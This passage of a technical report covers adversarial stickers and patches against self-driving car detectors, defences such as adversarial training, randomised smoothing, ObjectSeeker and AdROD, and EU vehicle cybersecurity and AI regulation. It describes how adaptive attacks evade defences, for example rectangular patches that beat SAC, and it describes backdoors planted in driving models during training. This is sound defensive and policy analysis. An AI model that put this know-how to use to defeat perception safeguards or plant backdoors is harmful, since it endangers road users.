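| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | 63% | 84% | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | 70% | 81% | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 94% | 90% | 1–2 s |
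| Adversarial training, mixed | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 95% | 89% | None |

Randomisation greatly reduced the close-range error but made distant cars appear 21 metres too near, which could make an automated car brake for no reason. With random noise instead of an attack, they appeared 24 metres too near, so randomisation itself probably caused the error. The diffusion model did well on both tasks, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres while the model cleans one image.

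Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is straightforward and effective, especially with mixed examples. They also warn that it harms accuracy at long range, because under random noise the retrained model placed cars 60 to 80 metres away 43 metres too near on average. This is weak evidence of a general long-range problem, since the same model's average error at that distance was less than 2 metres under the other three attacks.

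Training a detector on a single attack could make it more vulnerable to another. When Chen and colleagues trained a detector only on RP2 stickers, its average precision under the one-step attack was 41 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for one without this training. They also tried contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent different versions of the same image similarly, and found only modest gains.

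The paper reports no attack redesigned for the defended models, so the table shows how well each defence handles images altered to fool an undefended network.

### A guarantee within a radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Exact proofs take too much computation for large networks, so Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier around the existing network. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. That answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

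R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common class, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is

(0.5/2) · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof looks for the network that would suffer most from an attack. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, all the noisy copies shift with it. With two classes, the worst possible network has a flat boundary between them, at right angles to the shift. The probability of the correct class then falls to

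Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ).

A shift of 0.5 can lower the correct class's probability from 90 to 61 per cent, so the classifier still returns the correct class. A shift of 0.64 can lower it to 50 per cent, and any larger shift can change the answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. In practice the software estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

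A radius of 0.64 is small. In the colour image of 32 by 32 pixels from the linear example, it allows each of the 3,072 values to change by just under 3 of 255 steps. The faint change of 8 steps has an L2 norm of about 1.7. The patch that changes 307 values by 0.5 has a norm of

√307 × 0.5 ≈ 8.8,

nearly 14 times the certified radius. To certify that patch with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 6.8, when the whole range from black to white is only 1. No network could recognise a sign in that much noise. The patch may still fail against a smoothed classifier, but the proof no longer rules out its success.

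Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise. However, the same sticker covers more pixels in a larger image, so doubling the resolution in both directions also doubles the sticker's L2 norm.

The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, a classifier tuned for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of images correctly without an attack and was certifiably correct on 49 per cent. For a radius of 3, the figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent.

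### Certificates for patches

A defence against patches needs a limit on the patch's area instead of its L2 norm. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that blanking out a patch makes it harmless. Because the patch's location is unknown, the software draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, producing 120 partly blank copies. An ordinary detector searches every copy. Some copies contain no part of the patch, and the object may still be visible in one of them. The software then merges duplicate boxes and adds any object that the detector missed in the full image.

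To certify an object in a test image, a program goes through every permitted patch position and checks whether the detector still finds the object in at least one copy of the image with that area removed. If it does for every position, no single patch of the tested size can hide the object, whatever its pattern and however much the attacker knows.

The table shows the share of all objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify against one square patch covering 1 per cent of the image. They used two general photo collections and set the detector so that, without an attack, it found 80 per cent of the objects in VOC and 60 per cent in COCO.

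| Photo collection | Patch far from the object | Patch close to the object | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The last column covers patches on the object itself, such as a sticker on a stop sign. In COCO, only about a quarter of the objects that the detector normally finds have a guarantee against such a patch. The guarantee is weak, because a box that covers only a tiny part of the object counts as a detection. In a small trial with two patches of half the size, 5.1 per cent of VOC objects were certified against patches placed on them. The proof doesn't cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

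Average precision on unaltered images fell by about 1 point, but the detector has to run an extra 120 times per image. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second on VOC with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. Wu and colleagues measured a running time 97 times that of the undefended detector. In their tests with ObjectSeeker, three of four stop-sign attacks still succeeded in 60 to 76 per cent of images, and the fourth, which used a smoother pattern, in 29 per cent. The proof covers few objects with a patch on them, so these results don't contradict it.

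Some certified defences guarantee only that they will raise an alarm when a patch is present. That is easier to prove, but *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that such defences often have to use a fallback. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence of this kind for object detectors, raised a false alarm on 2.4 per cent of unaltered COCO images in Xiang's tests. If that rate carried over to a car camera taking 20 images a second, there would be a false alarm about every two seconds.

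Developers usually calculate certificates before deployment, on images known to be clean. On the road, any image might contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a patch has changed the network's answer, which is when the car needs a certificate, existing masking methods can never provide one, even if they recover the correct label.

MRCert tests each image with up to four masks at once and uses the pattern of predictions to determine whether the image is clean or contains one patch. It reached a certified accuracy of 35.1 per cent on ImageNet images attacked with patches 16 pixels wide. But it classifies whole images and doesn't locate objects, so it could not replace the detector in a car.

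### Checks while the car is driving

Because certificates cover so few objects, a car also needs ways to detect an attack as it happens. One clue is how an object disappears from the detector's output. A sign usually shrinks, becomes partly hidden or reaches the edge of the image before it disappears, but an attacked sign can vanish while it is large and in plain view.

In its on-demand mode, Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, responds when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three images. It generates up to ten variants of the detector from random numbers, gives each one the image with its pixels shuffled in a different way, and looks for the missing object where the tracker expects it. The variants react differently to an adversarial patch, so the patch is unlikely to fool all of them.

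The choice of waiting time is a compromise between blocking attacks and limiting computation. In an outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 3.3 per cent of the images when the software waited for the detector to miss the object in one image, 5.8 per cent when it waited for three, and 7.9 per cent when it waited for five. But with a wait of only one image, almost every brief lapse by the detector triggered the computationally intensive search. This mode also requires the detector to have found the object at least once.

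AdROD's continuous mode runs all ten variants on every image. On a small onboard computer, this reduced the processing speed from 67 to 5.4 images per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 km/h moves about 2 metres between images.

The detector in *AD²* compares three overlapping camera views with each other and with the previous moment. It needs no list of objects, so it can also protect an end-to-end model. It can reveal interference inside one camera, but a sticker on a sign looks the same to every camera and stays in place between images, so the views remain consistent.

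Nassi and colleagues' phantom detector judges each detected object with four small networks, one each for context, surface, brightness and apparent depth. A stop sign in an advertisement may look right but be too bright and in an odd place. This check covers a case that AdROD does not, because Wu and colleagues designed AdROD only for real objects that are hidden, mislabelled or misplaced. An attacker could also target the four networks, but one pattern would have to fool several of them at once.

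Maps and other sensors provide evidence that doesn't depend on the camera. A car whose map contains a stop sign can slow down even if the camera doesn't detect the sign. Maps are less useful against false signs, because a sign missing from the map may be a real one put up for new roadworks. Comparing LiDAR with the camera helps only when both can recognise the object. An attacker may also be able to deceive the LiDAR if its hardware protections fail.

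A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what is on the road, so the car needs a fallback. Sahu and colleagues suggest an alarm or a safe halt. But at level 4 there may be nobody to respond to an alarm, and the attacker may want the car to stop. An attacker who can make the check fail at will can block a road without making the car misread anything. Slowing down is often a better first response, since it shortens the braking distance and gives the cameras more time.

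If the extra detectors in AdROD's on-demand mode cannot find the missing object for some time, the software issues a warning and switches them off. The warning can mean that the attack succeeded or that there was never an object, so the planner needs a rule for handling it. For a stop sign, the car could keep the sign in memory until it has passed the spot, as several of the commercial cars in Wang's tests did.

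### When the attacker knows the defence

SAC, one of the filters that Wu and colleagues tested, uses a second network to find adversarial patches and remove them from the image. Its designers had mainly square patches in mind. It reduced the attack's success rate from 58.7 to 12.4 per cent for a square patch on a person, but only from 68.5 to 63.5 per cent for a rectangular patch.

An attacker who knows that a car uses SAC can raise the success rate from 12 to 64 per cent by printing the rectangular patch instead of the square one, without any new optimisation. A developer who tested only the square patch might conclude that SAC stops nearly four out of five attacks.

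An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence. Cohen and colleagues write that stronger attackers later broke most of the defences proposed without a guarantee. Sahu and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks on detectors like theirs are possible but think they may not be feasible against a real-time system. Adjusting a pattern while a car drives past may be difficult, but an attacker with a copy of the defence can design a sticker in advance.

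Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against attackers who knew its design and could generate their own detector variants, but did not know the random numbers in use at that moment. The most successful patch raised the attack's success rate from 19.5 to 25.7 per cent. When the researchers optimised patches against ten variants instead of two, the success rate fell to 15.3 per cent, even though the extra variants should have prepared the patches better for the real defence.

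They take this as evidence that the variety of detectors makes AdROD hard to attack. But the same patch worked on the undefended detector only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the patch optimised against two variants. The search had produced a poor patch, and a more patient attacker might find a better one. Low success in an adaptive test can indicate either a strong defence or a weak attack.

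### From image files to public roads

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that tests limited to still images, perception or digital changes rarely reveal the weaknesses of a whole autonomous system. Researchers can use each kind of test to answer a different question.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image files | Whether a model resists a defined change, over thousands of images | Effects of printing, light, cameras and driving |
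| Simulation | Whether errors cause missed stops or collisions, at many speeds and in repeated runs | Whether real cameras and cars behave like the simulated ones |
| Closed track or private road | Whether a physical attack works through a real camera as a car approaches | Other cars, weather and roads, since testers can make few runs |
| Public road | How often a defence raises false alarms in ordinary traffic | Resistance to attacks that testers cannot safely or legally stage there |

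AdROD's results depended heavily on the test. In each one, Wu and colleagues used SysAdv, the method behind the redesigned stop-sign attacks in the previous section. When they added the patch to photos digitally, it succeeded in 73 per cent of images without a defence and 19.5 per cent with AdROD's continuous mode. They then printed the patch and drove a camera towards the sign on a private road. Without a defence, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres but hid the sign in every image between 8 and 4 metres. With the continuous mode, it succeeded in 2.5 per cent of images over the whole approach.

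In a third-party vehicle security challenge, a car passed the sign at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 72 and 76 per cent of images without a defence, and in 22 and 31 per cent with the continuous mode. These rates are uncertain because they would fit samples of only 32 and 29 images. Still, the private-road result alone would suggest that the defence fails in one image in 40, whereas here it failed in one in three to five.

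The simulation tested whether such failures matter. The simulated car began to stop after the detector found the sign in three images within a short time, including two in a row. With AdROD in either mode, the car never missed the sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still never missed the sign in continuous mode, but it occasionally did in on-demand mode because it passed the sign before the tracker had enough images.

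Road tests are the best way to measure false alarms, but they must cover long distances. If a car drives 10,000 kilometres without a false emergency stop, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 per 10,000 kilometres. At that rate, a fleet that covers a million kilometres a day could still make up to 300 such stops daily. The same drive would provide almost no evidence about attacks, because the car would probably never encounter one.

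## Cybersecurity approval and risk analysis for vehicles

Carmakers have much the same freedom as researchers to choose which attacks they test a defence against. A manufacturer must test its security measures before it can sell a new type of car in the European Union, but its own risk analysis largely determines what it tests. The rules don't require it to try any specific attack on perception, or set a maximum success rate for attacks.

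The cybersecurity rules for vehicle approval come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and the EU has made them part of its type approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle type may be sold. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit.

### Auditing the company and the car

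The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (CSMS), the processes it uses to handle cyber risk. An approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, checks how the company finds, rates and treats risks, tests its vehicles, manages its suppliers and watches for new attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. If it expires or is withdrawn, the manufacturer may also lose the vehicle approvals that depend on it.

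The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type, for which it has to

- identify the critical parts of the vehicle and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment,
- protect the vehicle against the risks it has found with proportionate measures,
- test whether these measures work, and
- equip the vehicle to detect attacks and provide data for investigating them.

The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. It focuses on the risks that the assessment rated as high. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its measures are still effective. It must also deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days or months.

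The regulation does not specify whether the required data must include camera images, which may be the only evidence of an attack on perception.

### Delivering a corrected model

A manufacturer that learns of a successful sticker attack may retrain its detector and send the new version to cars already on the road. UN Regulation 156 governs such updates. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, summarises the regulation's requirements. The manufacturer must run a certified software update management system and renew the certificate at least every three years. It must send updates through a secure channel and sign them so that the car can verify their origin. It must also track versions and be able to return a car to an earlier version or a safe state.

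Regulation 155 also applies if the new model changes the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents its approval is based on. The manufacturer must then notify the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for a further assessment and test report. A detector retrained to resist stickers would probably require this notification, although the regulation doesn't mention model updates.

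A valid signature shows that the file came from the manufacturer and has not been altered since, but not that the new model is better. When Wu and colleagues retrained a detector against patches on stop signs, a patch on a pedestrian became slightly more effective. An update like that would pass every check on its origin, as would a model with a backdoor that the manufacturer had signed, knowingly or not. The NIS Cooperation Group points out that manufacturers verify the content of their own updates, and concludes that existing measures do not adequately deal with intentionally malicious updates.

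### From asset to risk value

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. It mentions the standard ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the standards bodies ISO and SAE began work on it in 2016 and published it in August 2021. Its method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe in seven steps:

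1. The analyst lists the assets that need protection and the damage scenarios, meaning the harm to road users if the protection fails.
2. A threat scenario describes how somebody could compromise an asset, for example by making its data incorrect.
3. The analyst rates the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
4. An attack path sets out the actions that would make the threat scenario happen.
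5. The analyst rates the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. The manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

The standard offers three example approaches to feasibility. The most detailed, based on attack potential, adds up scores for five factors.

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
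| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A higher total means a more difficult attack. Feasibility is high for totals up to 13, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. The standard's example matrix then converts the two ratings into a risk value.

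| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### One sticker, two cars

Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that the detectors in two cars miss it. The first car has a level 2 ADAS that stops at signs while the driver supervises. The second is a level 4 robotaxi with an ADS and nobody at the wheel. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from any manufacturer.

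In both cars, the asset is the detector's report of a stop sign ahead, and the attacker makes that report incorrect. The damage scenario is a car that crosses the junction without stopping and hits somebody. The robotaxi gets an impact rating of "severe" because the crash could kill people. For the ADAS, an analyst might choose "major" because the driver can still brake.

The attack path starts with the design of a pattern and ends with somebody sticking it to the sign. Anyone can do the sticking, but the design may need an expert. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates a whole path by its most demanding step, so one that includes the design scores 6 for expertise. The attacker could get a working pattern in three ways:

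| Factor | Copy a pattern known to fool this car | Design one on public detectors | Extract the car's own model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 11 | 28 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Very low |

The knowledge score is zero even in the last column because the attacker gets the model from a car that anyone can buy, not from confidential documents. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the highest feasibility among them. That gives a risk value of 4 for the ADAS and 5 for the robotaxi.

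### How the same attack can score 1 or 5

Almost every entry in this analysis is open to dispute, including whether the path in the middle column works. In Wang's tests on commercial cars, some patterns designed on public detectors fooled C2 but none fooled C1, so high feasibility is a fair rating for C2. C1's manufacturer could argue that an attacker would have to extract the car's model, which would reduce the rating to very low. But the failure of six patterns is limited evidence that others would also fail.

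Breier and Hou propose that a manufacturer should get no credit for a component's resistance to hardware attacks until it has the required evidence. The same rule would be useful for perception. A manufacturer that used adversarial training would have to test the model against adaptive attacks before lowering the feasibility rating.

Rating the window of opportunity also requires judgement. A stop sign stands in a public place, which suggests "easy", but the attacker has to work at the roadside without being stopped, which could justify "moderate". Choosing "moderate" raises the middle total from 11 to 14 and lowers the feasibility to medium. Breier and Hou cite industry experience that analysts interpret this factor in very different ways.

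In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated a similar attack, in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They rated its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and its overall risk as high. They rated poisoning training data as highly feasible because they considered it easy to inject manipulated images. Parsons and Li's doubts about false labels would support a lower rating. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective judgements and are not based on incident data.

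A manufacturer can also change the result by choosing another of the standard's approaches. The simplest looks only at how the attacker reaches the target: over a network (high feasibility), from an adjacent network (medium), locally (low) or physically (very low). The third approach uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software weaknesses:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U.

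V stands for the type of access, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to act. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the product of the other three factors is at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou show that both approaches therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating, however easy it is.

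A sticker on a sign may not count as a physical attack in this sense, because the attacker touches only the sign. The categories describe access to a computer, and none fits an altered object in front of a camera. The robotaxi's risk value is 2 if the analyst chooses "physical", and 4 if the analyst chooses "adjacent" because the attacker only has to be nearby.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge can matter just as much. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on a vehicle's control system. The version that requires no inside knowledge of the system scores 8 points, which gives it a high feasibility rating, while the other scores 21 and is rated low. Ratings can also change suddenly when somebody publishes a working attack that others can copy. If a pattern that fools C1 appeared online, C1 would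 move from the last column of the sticker table to the first. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, so they would have to account for the published pattern.

The supervising driver is the hardest part of comparing the two cars. A driver who brakes makes a collision less likely but not less harmful, so the ADAS may not deserve a lower impact rating. The feasibility factors measure the attacker's effort, so they don't account for the driver either. The safety standard ISO 26262 separately rates whether a driver can control a hazard, and Pavlitska and colleagues gave adversarial misclassification the worst controllability rating because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on.

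| Assumption about the attack | Feasibility | ADAS, crediting the driver | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern from public detectors works, easy window | High | 4 | 5 |
| The same pattern, moderate window | Medium | 3 | 4 |
| The attacker must extract the car's model | Very low | 1 | 2 |
| The analyst uses the attack-vector approach and chooses "physical" | Very low | 1 | 2 |

If the analyst gives the driver no credit, the ADAS gets the same values as the robotaxi.

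These differences affect the approval because the authority concentrates its tests on high risks. If a manufacturer arrives at a risk value of 1 or 2, the authority has little reason to test the vehicle on a sign with stickers. The value also influences how the manufacturer treats the risk. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by checking signs against a map, or avoid it by keeping the system off roads with stop signs. It could also retain the risk on the assumption that the driver is watching, although the manufacturer of the robotaxi cannot assume this. The standard requires a manufacturer that retains the risk to record its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim.

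A single number may be the wrong way to describe these attacks. According to Breier and Hou, Schröder and Breier studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that one value cannot express the attacker's effort.

### Sensors in Annex 5

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer's risk assessment must consider. Experts disagree about whether the list covers attacks on perception. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023), who work for the BSI, the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT, write in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* that the regulation does not consider AI-related aspects and applies only to conventional software. The NIS Cooperation Group, however, states that the list explicitly includes manipulated and spoofed sensor inputs.

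The annex does not mention AI, machine learning, cameras, LiDAR or perception. Sensors appear in three places:

- Under external connections, the annex lists "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors".
- Under physical manipulation, it lists replacing a sensor with an unauthorised one and manipulating the information a sensor collects. The example is a magnet that misleads a sensor on the gearbox.
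- Among the countermeasures, it suggests comparing data from different sources to deal with manipulated sensor data. This suggestion belongs to an entry on evading monitoring systems.

The magnet is a good parallel to a sticker on a road sign, because the gearbox sensor correctly measures a magnetic field that somebody has altered, just as a camera correctly records an altered sign. But the magnet is attached to the car, while the sign is beside the road and belongs to somebody else. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could argue that stickers on a metal plate are not such a threat.

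The table matches attacks on perception with the closest entries in the annex.

| Attack | Closest entry | Listed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| False laser or radio signals | Interference with sensors | Security controls for systems with remote access |
| Sticker on a sign | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |
| Backdoor in a supplier's model | Software engineered to enable an attack | Good practice in development |
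| Copying the model from a car | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control |

The countermeasures in the first two rows would do little, because the attacker doesn't need access to any of the car's systems. The regulation then requires the manufacturer to find another appropriate measure but gives no guidance on what that might be for a neural network.

The regulation therefore has no rules specific to AI, as Alagarswamy and colleagues say, but it still applies to AI because it covers the whole vehicle and requires manufacturers to assess "any other relevant risk" beyond those it lists. An authority could refuse approval to a manufacturer that had ignored a relevant sticker attack. The EU assessment is right that the list includes manipulated sensor information, but it overstates how explicit the wording is. It puts "manipulation of sensors and perception data" in quotation marks,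 although that phrase doesn't appear in the regulation. Researchers from BSI, ZF and TÜViT responded to the gap by proposing their own requirements, which a later section covers.

### The EU's 107 risks

The EU assessment, which is not legally binding, is dated 30 January 2026 and was published on 13 February with the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026). Experts from the member states identified 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles and rated the impact and likelihood of each. They rated fourteen as "critical" in impact and "medium" in likelihood, the highest combination any risk received.

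Two of these top risks directly concern the models covered here. In the first (RS_50), an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how an ADAS or ADS functions. In the second (RS_51), a hostile country plants a backdoor in the system during training so that it misbehaves abroad in certain situations or after a certain command. Most of the other top risks involve conventional intrusions, manipulated updates, batteries, charging or suppliers under foreign pressure.

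The NIS Cooperation Group found no recorded attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI. It adds that such an attack would be difficult to prove and attribute, and that the experts it consulted considered one plausible. As evidence, it cites successful demonstrations of Eykholt's stickers, Nassi's phantoms and Sato's LiDAR attack at 60 km/h. It does not mention the many failures in Wang's tests, so it gives a one-sided picture of how reliably stickers work. A medium likelihood is still defensible because two patterns fooled C2.

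According to the assessment, existing measures for sensors are adequate if the sensors are sufficiently isolated from the vehicle's critical systems and cannot change its behaviour beyond their intended function. These conditions address attackers who break into a sensor or use it to reach other systems. A camera that records a sign altered with stickers meets both conditions but still passes on a misleading image. The assessment assigns such errors to the processing and decision-making systems, where RS_50 belongs.

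For RS_50, it concludes that the current approval rules address the risk if manufacturers and authorities implement them properly. That depends largely on its generous reading of Annex 5. The rules require manufacturers to consider the risk but don't specify a test of whether a detector resists stickers.

The assessment expresses less confidence about suppliers that a foreign government could coerce. It finds that the approval rules mainly serve traffic safety and do not sufficiently protect against hidden functions that a supplier builds in on purpose. Its conclusions list changes to a vehicle's AI by such a supplier as RS_50, but the description matches RS_51. Its first recommendation is that the Commission and the member states find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for processing and decision-making systems. This could make tampering during training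 less likely, but it would not prevent someone from attaching a printed adversarial pattern to a stop sign.

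## AI standards and law for vehicles

Carmakers analyse deliberate attacks under Regulation 155 and also follow safety standards written mainly for unintended failures. A stop sign with stickers doesn't fit neatly into either category, because someone altered it on purpose but the car fails in much the same way as it would in front of a dirty sign.

### One misread sign, four safety standards

Suppose a level 4 robotaxi misses a stop sign with stickers on it and drives into the junction. The oldest relevant standard is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose second edition dates from 2018. It covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction, for example when a memory error corrupts the detector's parameters. Analysts rate each hazard on three scales:

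- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how hard it is for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

The standard combines the ratings using a lookup table, but if none of them is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

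For a robotaxi, missing a stop sign is rated S3 for severity because it can kill somebody, E4 for exposure because a car in town meets stop signs on almost every trip, and C3 for controllability because nobody in the car is ready to brake. These add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D. In a level 2 car, if at least 90 per cent of drivers would brake in time, controllability improves to C2 and the rating drops to ASIL C. The rarity of attacks does not lower the rating, because exposure depends on how often the car meets stop signs.

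A higher Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) brings stricter rules for development and testing. For ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures in a billion operating hours. A detector that misses one stop sign in 10,000, in a car that passes ten an hour, makes a million errors in that time. The target doesn't cover these errors or those caused by an adversarial sticker, because the hardware is working in both cases. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires safety engineers to exchange information with their cybersecurity colleagues, but it has no method for analysing attacks.

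ISO 21448 (2022) deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough. If a branch hides part of a stop sign, the detector's confidence may fall below the threshold even though no component has failed. In the standard's terms, the branch is a triggering condition. Developers must look for such conditions, including ones they have not yet thought of, then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

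Stickers that a football fan put on the sign would also count as a triggering condition. The same stickers put there to cause a crash would fall outside ISO 21448, because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats. The detector makes the same error in both cases, so a fix for one may well help with the other. However, the argument about acceptable risk does not apply to deliberate attacks. A manufacturer might accept an error caused by a pattern that appears by chance on one sign in a million, but once the pattern is online, anyone can put it on as many signs as they like.

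ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of both standards to AI. Developers start from a requirement for the vehicle, such as stopping at every stop sign, and work out what the neural network must achieve, for instance how far away it must detect the sign. They then specify the training and test data, check the data for gaps, test the network and monitor it after release. They also write an assurance argument, which sets out the evidence that the network is safe enough. For the sign with stickers, the developers would have to consider whether the data contain enough partly covered signs.

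The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 covers faulty outputs, design errors and hardware errors in AI components. It doesn't list attacks, but a network that misreads a sign with stickers on it has produced a faulty output, whether or not the stickers were an attack. Developers could therefore include adversarial patches in their tests, though the document doesn't prescribe which patches to use or how many errors are acceptable.

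ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the whole vehicle, mainly at automation levels 3 and 4. The misread sign is then one event in a chain that developers can break elsewhere, for instance by comparing the camera with a map or slowing the vehicle when the two disagree. ISO/TS 5083 is the only one of the four standards whose scope includes security as part of making automated driving safe. However, it contains no test with altered signs, and detailed analysis of an attacker still takes place under ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer that follows all four standards therefore still relies on the same disputed feasibility ratings to decide how seriously to take the sticker attack.

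### The AI Act's indirect route to cars

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is more specific about attackers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Developers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to these threats. The article sets no maximum error rate and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

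A network that detects stop signs for a robotaxi is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval, so the EU AI Act classifies it as high-risk. But Article 15 doesn't bind the carmaker directly, because Article 2(2) exempts products regulated by the laws in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act. Those laws include the EU's type-approval regulations for cars. According to Recital 49, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, lawmakers wanted to avoid interfering with the existing approval and enforcement authorities in each sector.

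The Act instead amends two vehicle laws. Article 107 adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/858, the framework for type approval. Under that paragraph, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts delegated acts on AI safety components. Article 109 does the same for implementing acts on automated vehicles under the General Safety Regulation, whose EUR-Lex entry, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), lists the AI Act among its amendments. Carmakers have to meet a rule on adversarial examples only after the Commission writes one into vehicle law.

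The phrase "taken into account" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom. It could copy Article 15 into the vehicle rules, add a specific test, or conclude that Regulation 155 already covers the matter. The last option is plausible because the EU's risk assessment found the approval rules adequate against adversarial attacks if authorities implement them properly.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found in March 2025 that no drafts of the adapted vehicle rules existed and that nobody could tell how closely they would follow the AI Act. In July 2025, the testing company TÜV Rheinland published *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2025) in the German parliament's lobby register. The company expects changes to Regulation 2018/858 and wants independent testers to keep their role. It has a commercial interest in that role, but a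 manufacturer that tests only its own detector also has an interest in the result.

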